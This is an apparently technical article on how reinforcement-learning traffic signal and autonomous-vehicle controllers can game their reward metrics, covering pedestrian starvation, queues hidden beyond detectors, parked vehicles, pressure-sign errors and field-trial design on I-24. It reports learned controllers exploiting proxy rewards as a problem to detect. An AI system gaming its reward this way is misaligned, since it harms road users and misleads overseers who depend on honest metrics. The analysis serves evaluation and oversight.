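SUMO-RL's average speed metric returns 1.0, the best possible score, when there are no vehicles at the junction. (Flow's version returns zero, as described earlier.) This does little harm at a single junction, because one car waiting at a red light with no other traffic scores 0, so the controller raises its score by letting the car go.

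The score for an empty street is more of a problem with several junctions. If traffic moves through two consecutive signals on a street at 40% of the speed limit, both score 0.4. If the first stays red, it scores 0 and the second, now empty, scores 1.0. The average rises from 0.4 to 0.5 although nobody gets through. Controllers that share the average as their reward would be rewarded for this. If each has its own reward, the first gains nothing by staying red, but the second may still score 1.0 for a street that the first has closed. Counting the vehicles that leave the network would reveal both cases.

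Detectors undercount queues that extend beyond their range. Suppose each detector covers the last 60 metres before the light, enough for eight standing cars, and thirty cars are queuing on one road and six on the other. If a green light releases ten cars from the long queue, twenty remain and its detector still counts eight, whereas a green for the short queue lowers the count by six. A controller rewarded for low counts would therefore keep serving the short queue as long as cars arrive there. Measuring travel time on each road, starting well upstream of the detector, would reveal the neglected queue.

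SUMO-RL needs no detectors, but it counts only vehicles on the incoming lane, so a short lane has the same effect. It also leaves out vehicles that cannot enter the simulation, as with the entry delays discussed earlier.

### Twelve rewards at one junction in Manchester

Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, trained the same kind of controller with each of twelve reward functions. They simulated a four-arm junction in Greater Manchester in SUMO, with demand calibrated on three and a half months of sensor data. The controller was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the future reward of each available action. It chose between green for the main road and green for the side roads, and could extend a green by 0.6 seconds any number of times.

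For each reward, the researchers trained ten controllers and kept the best. They tested it in 100 half-hour simulations at each of three levels of demand and measured how long the average vehicle stood still.

| Reward | Wait at 1,714 vehicles per hour (s) | Wait at 2,117 (s) | Wait at 2,400 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Change in queue length | 6.5 | 9.0 | 18.9 |
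| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Conventional vehicle-actuated signal | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Average speed did best here, which is less surprising than the merge experiments may suggest, because the test scenarios fix demand and a signal in the middle of the simulated roads cannot stop a car just inside the entrance. Vehicles that the signal holds back on the covered approaches still count in the average. The queue reward counts only vehicles within sensor range, so a controller could hide a long queue beyond the sensors. The evaluation covered all vehicles, so this would have lowered the result, but there was no sign of it.

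The two queue rewards gave almost the same waits at the lower demands, as the equation for discounted changes predicts.

Oddly, the controllers trained on stopped time, which is also the metric, did far worse on it at the highest demand than the controllers trained on speed. The researchers suggest that stopped time is harder to learn from because it also reflects earlier moments, while speeds and queues describe a single moment. Whatever the cause, these controllers had not learned to score well on the metric, so their good behaviour on other measures would be little evidence about it.

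The study chose controllers by waiting time and reported only that metric. If any of the other nine runs for a given reward closed a side road, the table would not show it.

### Throughput and the side road

A throughput reward can in principle favor keeping a minor road on red, much like the closed ramp discussed earlier. Suppose a lane discharges 1,800 vehicles per hour of green, and a 90-second cycle loses 10 seconds to phase changes. If the main road has more traffic than it can discharge, serving both roads lets through a total of 1,600 vehicles an hour, while keeping the main road on green lets through 1,800, none of them from the side road. As at the intersections without lights, this increases the reward only if the main road can fill the junction by itself.

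Demand was heavy enough for the Manchester controllers to hold one road on green, but the published results do not suggest that they did. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton, 2020) repeated the experiment at the same junction with pedestrians, who had their own phase with all vehicles at red. Under the throughput reward, vehicles waited much longer than under most other rewards, but pedestrians waited only 24 seconds in normal traffic, compared with 38 under the conventional signal. A controller that holds one road on green would make pedestrians wait far longer.

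Constant switching would fit these numbers better, and there is a reason to expect it, because the controller is rewarded for throughput per decision, not per second. If one vehicle leaves every two seconds of green, extending a green by 0.6 seconds gives a reward of 0.3. Switching also takes one decision, but if it involves 5 seconds of lost time and 7 seconds of minimum green, it gives a reward of 3.5. Switching therefore gives more reward per decision, even though it gives less per second (0.29 against 0.5). Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton note that several of the rewards, including throughput, depend on the length of the phase. Neither study describes what the throughput controllers did, so constant switching remains a guess, though counting phase changes in a replay would settle it.

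None of the signal studies here reports arrivals separately for each road, so none of them could show a starved minor road directly.

### Pedestrians who hardly ever cross

The clearest documented case of starvation at a signal run by a learned controller involves pedestrians. Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton tested 30 rewards, each a weighted sum of a vehicle term and a pedestrian term. The table gives average waits in seconds for some of these rewards.

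| Reward | Vehicles, normal traffic | Pedestrians, normal traffic | Vehicles, overloaded junction | Pedestrians, overloaded junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, equal weights | 6.4 | 849.5 | 14.4 | 849.5 |
| Delay, 95% weight on pedestrians | 7.9 | 26.2 | 21.0 | 47.3 |
| Queue length | 7.9 | 16.5 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Average speed and number of waiting pedestrians | 7.9 | 14.8 | 24.8 | 15.6 |
| Longest queue first (a fixed rule) | 6.9 | 196.1 | 21.6 | 596.3 |
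| Conventional vehicle-actuated signal | 10.6 | 38.4 | 38.1 | 56.3 |

With equal weights, the delay reward gave the shortest vehicle waits in normal traffic, but it did so by "rarely, if ever, serving pedestrians". The reported pedestrian waits suggest that pedestrians never got a green. If they arrived evenly over a half-hour simulation and were never served, they would wait about 900 seconds on average before it ended, which matches the reported average at all levels of demand.

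This is manipulation of the vehicle waiting time metric, and anyone who published only the vehicle results would have called the controller the best in normal traffic. It is less clear whether the controller exploited its reward, which included pedestrian waiting time. The researchers say that training converged only for vehicles, but they do not report how each controller scored on its own reward. This controller may therefore have increased its reward by making pedestrians wait longer so that vehicles waited less, or it may have failed to learn what the pedestrian phase was for. The sensors could also have contributed, since they detect whether anyone is waiting at a crossing but not how many people are.

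Weighting pedestrians more heavily mostly fixed the delay reward, but the right weight depended on the form of the reward. With the throughput reward, a heavier pedestrian weight lengthened waits for both vehicles and pedestrians in normal traffic. The queue and speed rewards needed no tuning.

(The printed formula for the speed rewards adds the pedestrians' waiting to the score, which would pay the controller for making people wait. The short waits in the table suggest that the code subtracts it.)

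SUMO-RL can enforce a maximum green time, but with three phases, a controller could still alternate between two and never serve the third. A maximum red time for each movement, including the crossings, is safer. Even without that limit, starvation is easy to detect by computing the longest red time from the log.

### From one junction to a city

In a calibrated simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, the ranking from Manchester was almost reversed. Koohy and colleagues gave each signal its own DQN and compared eleven rewards with MOVA, a commercial system used in the UK. They trained with each reward 20 times and, unlike the Manchester studies, averaged over all the runs.

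| Reward | Average wait, normal demand (s) | Average wait, 1.5 times the demand (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, scaled by the longest wait | 28.8 | 174.4 |
| Longest wait times queue length | 40.9 | 117.6 |
| Queue length (all vehicles on incoming lanes) | 66.6 | 320.4 |
| MOVA | 163.0 | 219.6 |
| Pressure | 274.8 | 652.3 |
| Average speed | 1,282.1 | 1,380.3 |

Under the speed reward, vehicles spent about 89% of their trip standing still. Koohy and colleagues suspect that the signals disrupted each other's learning, since each one changes the traffic that its neighbours receive, and that the effect was strongest at quiet junctions. They did not test this or describe how the signals behaved, so the result could be an exploit or a training failure. The speed reward had passed at a single junction, but in a network it was the second worst reward, ahead of only a scaled version of itself.

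The true differences may be larger than those in the table. SUMO's output left out trips still under way at the end, which the researchers note can make a worse controller look better. They set demand at only 1.5 times the normal level partly for this reason. Including unfinished trips in the output, as described for entry delay, would have removed this reason for limiting demand.

At the higher demand, the best reward combined queue length with the longest wait. Koohy and colleagues think that a reward based on queue length alone favours the direction with the most traffic and leaves some crossing cars waiting a long time. That is plausible, but they don't report waiting times by direction.

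### Training for lower emissions

Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023) come closer to a proper cross-metric test in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, because they tracked both the reward and the objective during training. The objective was low CO2 emissions at a simple crossing of two roads. A DQN chose a phase every five seconds in hour-long simulations, and SUMO's emission model supplied the CO2 figures.

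They used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how each reward varied with emissions across training episodes. A value of −1 means that in every pair of episodes, the one with the higher reward had the lower emissions.

| Reward | Correlation with emissions | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Low emissions | −1.00 | Stuck at high emissions after the first episode |
| High speed | −0.83 | Low emissions |
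| Short queues | −0.36 | Some reduction |
| Little braking | +0.51 | No reduction |
| Short queues and little braking, equal weights | −0.89 | Lowest emissions |

The braking reward is a documented case of a proxy that correlates with emissions in the wrong direction. The correlation of +0.51 means that in about three out of four pairs of episodes, the one with the better braking score had higher emissions. The reward's definition may explain this, because a car standing at a red light is not braking, so a signal can reduce braking by leaving a queue in place. The paper does not say whether the controller did this. Recording the queue length or the number of stops per vehicle would show whether it did.

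This correlation is more useful than the one criticised earlier because the policy changes from episode to episode during training, whereas the earlier correlation came from repeated runs of a single controller. It still doesn't predict how well a metric will work as a reward. Emissions correlate perfectly with themselves, but they were another objective that worked badly as a reward.

Mixing rewards did not reliably help. A mix of queue length and braking worked best at equal weights and poorly near either extreme, while a mix of queue length and speed worked only if the weight on queue length was close to zero. Each combination had six controllers, each trained for about 30 simulated hours, so longer training might change some of these results.

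### When queues and pressure stand for travel time

Travel time is difficult to use as a reward because it depends on many things the signal cannot control and responds late to what the signal does. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) asserts that minimising queue length is equivalent to minimising total travel time, which would allow queue length to be used as the reward instead.

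The calculation used earlier for outflow shows when this is true. Adding up only the stationary vehicles over time, instead of all vehicles present, gives total stopped time, which is total travel time minus the time spent moving. If the time spent moving is fixed, shorter queues mean shorter journeys. But a car that creeps along a 200-metre approach at 2 m/s takes 100 seconds, instead of about 14 at 50 km/h, and never counts as queuing. The equivalence also requires the sum to cover the whole road network and the whole episode, including vehicles waiting to enter.

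Counting all vehicles on the incoming lanes, as Koohy and colleagues did, removes the creeping problem. Their signals still did better with waiting-time rewards, possibly because each one measured traffic only at its own junction. A signal can reduce its count by sending cars into a jam at the next junction.

Pressure is supposed to prevent that by taking the road ahead into account. It comes from max-pressure control, a fixed rule that gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. Varaiya proved in 2013 that this rule keeps queues from growing without limit whenever some signal plan could serve the demand, assuming the roads have unlimited room. This doesn't guarantee short travel times, and the proof doesn't cover a controller trained with pressure as its reward.

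The formula also matters. The survey defines a junction's pressure as the sum of the absolute pressures of all movements, so an imbalance in either direction counts against the controller. SUMO-RL subtracts approaching vehicles from leaving ones and keeps the sign. With 10 cars approaching and 40 stuck on the exit road, its pressure is +30, better than the 0 of an empty junction. If those 40 cars stand between two signals, they add 40 to the first signal's score and subtract 40 from the second's. The jam would therefore not change the score of two controllers that share the sum, though it would show up immediately in travel time.

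Koohy and colleagues describe pressure as a difference, but their printed formula subtracts both incoming and outgoing vehicles, so their poor result may be for a different quantity. OpenEnv describes pressure as incoming minus outgoing vehicles. A controller that maximised this literally would be rewarded for a queue on the approach. Before training on any version, it helps to compute the reward by hand for an empty junction, a jammed approach and a jammed exit, and check that the empty junction scores best.

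## Checking metrics in road trials and deployment

A simulator keeps a list of the vehicles scheduled to enter, records every vehicle on the network, and can run the same traffic again without the controller. On a real road, nobody has a list of the drivers who wanted to travel at a given time. Detectors cover only a limited stretch, and the same rush hour can't be repeated without the controller.

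Early physical experiments avoided most of these problems by using a ring. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes tests with 21 or 22 cars, one of them an AV, on a 260-metre circular track with no merging lanes, intersections or boundaries. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a ring test in which an AV smoothed out a stop-and-go wave, which returned when the AV went back to human driving. By switching the controller on and off, researchers can compare the same drivers on the same road within minutes. On a highway, the drivers and traffic change continually.

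### The 100-vehicle test on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium ran 100 automated vehicles in morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth stop-and-go waves and save fuel. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes it as the largest field experiment of its kind.

A server computed target speeds for each lane about once a minute from live traffic data and the AVs' reports. In 97 of the cars, a policy trained with PPO then chose the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control. A human driver sat at the wheel and turned the system on in an assigned lane.

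The policy had little room to do harm because it could not set a speed below 20 mph (about 9 m/s) or a gap longer than about two seconds. With these settings, a car stops only when the traffic ahead of it stops, so it could not have parked on an open road as the AVs did in Pan and colleagues' merge.

Before the road test, the team compared 12 vehicle controllers, each with two versions of the server's planner, in simulations of stop-and-go waves, a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic. They measured fuel economy, throughput and speed against a human baseline. They wanted a controller that saved fuel in the waves without reducing throughput or speed, raised throughput at the bottleneck, and made nothing worse in free flow. This is a cross-metric test like the one described earlier, but the evaluator still has to repeat it on the road.

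### When the reward is fuel

A reward that penalises fuel use at each step can also favour a parked AV. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car burns 0.3 grams of fuel per second when standing and 1.5 when driving at 25 m/s. Over 50 seconds, the standing car uses 15 grams and the moving one 75, so the standing car gets the smaller penalty. The moving car does better on fuel per kilometre, because the standing car burns fuel without covering any distance.

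Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related controller from the same project that sets acceleration directly. They note that an AV can minimise energy use and acceleration by stopping or by keeping extreme gaps. They give this as a reason for the design of their reward, rather than as something they saw in training. The reward is

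$$r_t = -\frac{c_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_t^i - c_2a_t^2 - c_3\,\mathbb{1}\left[h_t \notin [h_{\min}, h_{\max}]\right] - c_4\frac{h_t}{v_t}\,\mathbb{1}\left[h_t>10,\ v_t>1\right]$$

Here $E_t^i$ is the fuel use of vehicle $i$, $a_t$ the AV's acceleration, $h_t$ the gap ahead of it in metres, and $v_t$ its speed in m/s. Each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The sum covers the AV and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it.

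Counting the followers' fuel discourages an AV from saving its own fuel in ways that make the cars behind it brake and accelerate. But it doesn't discourage stopping, because the training road has a single lane, so a stopped AV also stops its followers, and they too burn little fuel per second.

The gap limits restrict how long an AV can stop. The upper limit is 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever is longer, and beyond it the simulator overrides the policy and makes the AV accelerate. If the car ahead drives off at 10 m/s, an AV can stand still for at most 12 seconds. The last term of the reward does less to discourage stopping than it seems to, because it applies only above 1 m/s. With the published coefficient of 0.005, it penalises an AV rolling at 1.1 m/s behind a 100-metre gap by about 0.45 per step but doesn't penalise a stationary one.

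Long gaps within the limits can still reduce throughput. Suppose vehicles follow 1.8 seconds apart, which gives 2,000 vehicles per hour, and one AV in every 25 stays six seconds behind the car ahead. Flow then falls by about 9% unless other cars move into the gaps. Lichtlé and colleagues found lower throughput in their simulations, together with fuel savings of over 15% on recorded drives with many waves. They present this as a trade-off, which an evaluation based only on fuel economy would miss.

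The reward for the cruise-control version also includes the fuel use of several vehicles and a penalty for gaps outside a set range, and it adds a penalty for departing from the server's target speed.

### What the two test days can show

A system of 276 roadside cameras, I-24 MOTION, recorded the paths of all vehicles on about four miles of the highway. Lee and colleagues divided the data into boxes of 200 metres by 10 seconds and applied Edie's definitions to each. Dividing the fuel used in a box by the distance driven there gives fuel per metre for all traffic, including the human drivers. (The fuel figures are estimates from a vehicle model, since cameras cannot measure fuel.)

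They then compared Wednesday 16 November, when the controllers were active 38% of the time, with Thursday 17 November, when the figure was 78%. Wednesday's map had a large patch of high fuel use where all the nearby AVs had their controllers off, and Thursday's had no patch of similar size. In one wave on Wednesday, the stop-and-go motion weakened as AVs with active controllers passed through, grew when four AVs with inactive controllers followed, and weakened again behind several active ones.

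These observations are encouraging, but they do not establish how much the controllers helped. Traffic differs between a Wednesday and a Thursday even without controllers. The researchers did not randomize engagement, which rose because drivers had become more comfortable with the system and communication had become more reliable. If drivers also tended to switch the controller off in difficult traffic, fuel use would be higher when it was off even if the controllers had no effect. Lee and colleagues say only that the AVs may have made some positive contribution.

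A separate analysis, *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023), examines a single car with a hand-designed controller in the same test. It reports that the car dissipated a stop-and-go wave, judging by the variance of speed along vehicle paths. Lower variance is a sensible sign of smoother traffic, but parked cars have zero variance, so this metric should also be reported with travel time.

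The studies described so far document learned controllers manipulating congestion metrics only in simulators, not on public roads. Lee and colleagues report no manipulation on I-24, but this is only weak evidence about other controllers, because the I-24 policy could barely hold traffic back and a comparison of two days could easily miss delay that had moved elsewhere.

### Where to put the detectors

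Detectors should extend upstream beyond the longest expected queue and onto every ramp. Otherwise a controller can improve the measurements by moving the queue outside the measured area, as with the scope errors in simulation. Even four miles can be too short, because a stop-and-go wave travelling at 15 km/h leaves that stretch in about 26 minutes. Treiber and Helbing required free-flowing traffic at every edge of the measured area in their A8 study, and the same condition is a practical check here.

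With enough detector coverage, vehicle counts at the edges of the network can replace the simulator's list of scheduled entries. Total travel time then follows from the same bookkeeping as for outflow. The detectors have to count arrivals upstream of any queue, or the total will leave out the vehicles waiting to reach the first detector. Placing them there serves the same purpose as the entry-delay correction.

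Small counting errors accumulate quickly. If 6,000 vehicles pass per hour and the exit detectors miss 1% of them, the calculation treats 60 more vehicles each hour as still on the road. Over two hours, this adds 120 vehicle-hours of false delay, more than the 100 vehicle-hours a controller would save by shortening 12,000 journeys by 30 seconds each. The evaluator can check for this drift by comparing total arrivals and departures over a period that begins and ends with a nearly empty road, and can time a sample of journeys as a second check.

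Camera data has a related weakness. The system on I-24 did not track vehicles from one processing server to the next, so it recorded a full journey as at least ten fragments, which software then joined. Edie's totals can still be calculated by adding up the fragments' distances and times, provided that none are missing or counted twice, but individual journey times are right only if the fragments are joined correctly.

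Few roads have a system that records vehicle paths. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) lists systems in Munich, Minneapolis and Osaka, among others, but several of the testbeds in its comparison rely mainly on short-range radio links to equipped vehicles. Commercial speed data is easier to get, but *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the feed used on I-24 as about three minutes late and averaged over all lanes. An average over four lanes can hide one very slow lane, and speed data doesn't show how many vehicles never arrived.

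### Fixing the metrics and reporting the losers

Before the trial, the evaluator should write down the metrics, the stretch of road, the hours and the rule for excluding days with accidents. This guards against choosing whichever result looks best. If the controller has no effect, the chance that at least one of 20 independent comparisons passes the usual 5% significance test is 64%. A detailed map of fuel use allows far more than 20 comparisons. Exploring the map is a good way to find hypotheses, but testing them requires data from other days.

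The controller should also stay the same throughout the evaluation. Lee and colleagues designed their system so that the team could choose a controller using data from a test less than 24 hours earlier. This is useful during development, but a road operator can't tell from an average over several versions which one to install.

Total travel time should be among the metrics, although, as with the closed ramp, it can hide one group's losses. Suppose 12,000 drivers on the main road save 10 seconds each, while 600 on a ramp lose three minutes each. The total improves by about 3 vehicle-hours. Reporting the average and 95th-percentile delay separately for the worst-served approach reveals the ramp drivers' loss. A trial judged by fuel needs the same breakdown, since cars idling on an unmeasured ramp burn fuel that the highway total doesn't include.

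### Comparing with traffic that never happened

Without an identical run to compare against, the evaluator has to use other periods. One way is to pair similar days, such as Tuesdays in consecutive weeks, and toss a coin to decide which day in each pair gets the active controller. Pairing reduces differences in demand, and the coin toss prevents anyone from choosing the easier day for the controller.

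In *Energy-Efficient Driving in Connected Corridors via Minimum Principle Control* (2022), slope and weather made fuel economy differ by 2–3% between directions of travel, even on a closed test track, so the researchers ran each experiment in both directions and averaged the results. The variation is likely to be much larger on a public road.

To estimate roughly how long a trial must run, suppose that chance alone makes delay differ between paired days with a standard deviation of 20%. The average difference over $n$ pairs then has a standard error of $20\%/\sqrt{n}$. A 10% improvement equals two standard errors with 16 pairs, and a 5% improvement does with 64. Under these assumptions, a single week of testing can detect only a large effect.

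Switching the controller on and off within a morning would produce more comparisons, but a jam that forms in one period carries over into the next. If the controller builds up a queue and is then switched off, the delay is counted in the human drivers' results. Comparing whole rush hours is more reliable because the road clears in between. If shorter periods are unavoidable, the evaluator should leave time between them for traffic to recover, and vary the order of the on and off periods because demand rises and falls over the morning.

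The test vehicles should drive the same routes on the comparison days, with their controllers off. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the controller with the effect of adding 100 cars to the road. The CIRCLES team split its fleet between two routes because running all the AVs on a single loop would probably have caused a queue on an exit ramp that could reach back onto the highway.

The main result should compare days by their assigned condition, whether or not drivers kept the controller on. Low engagement then makes the estimated effect smaller, but drivers who switch the controller off in heavy traffic can't make it look better than it is. Reporting engagement separately helps to explain a disappointing result.

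### Keeping a record after deployment

A successful trial is evidence only about the controller tested, under the trial's conditions. Operators later retrain controllers, change rewards and extend them to other roads. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document for recording such changes. The document has six parts, covering basic details of the system, what it optimises and why, whom it affects, how it works, how it was evaluated, and how its operators will maintain it. The paper's appendix applies the format to Flow.

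The most useful distinction for traffic is between performance metrics, which are part of the reward or guide the designers' tuning, and oversight metrics, which people monitor but leave out of the reward. The document also lists known cases of reward hacking in the same field and sets triggers for a review, such as a metric crossing a threshold or a demand from a group with the right to request an audit. A changelog records each revision and the reason for it.

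In an invented example, a city installs a learned ramp meter. The first report names outflow as the performance metric and the 95th-percentile ramp wait as an oversight metric, with a review if the wait exceeds four minutes. It lists ramp closure as a possible failure. Months later, the wait has fallen to two minutes, but residents complain about traffic on their streets. Drivers have learned to avoid the ramp, so its queue is shorter. The second version of the report adds ramp demand and traffic counts on nearby streets as oversight metrics, and the changelog cites the complaints.

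Gilbert and colleagues call this kind of change exogenous feedback, meaning that the surroundings shift in response to the system. In their example from Los Gatos, California, routing algorithms sent drivers along a shortcut that could not handle the traffic, and suburban roads became congested. A trial of a few weeks may end before drivers have changed their habits, so some measurements need to continue for as long as the controller runs.

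The format is a proposal, and filling it in does not prevent manipulation. Its value depends on whether someone measures the oversight metrics and has the authority to switch the controller off. If the city later adds the street counts to the reward, they stop being an independent check, and the next version of the report needs another measure to replace them.
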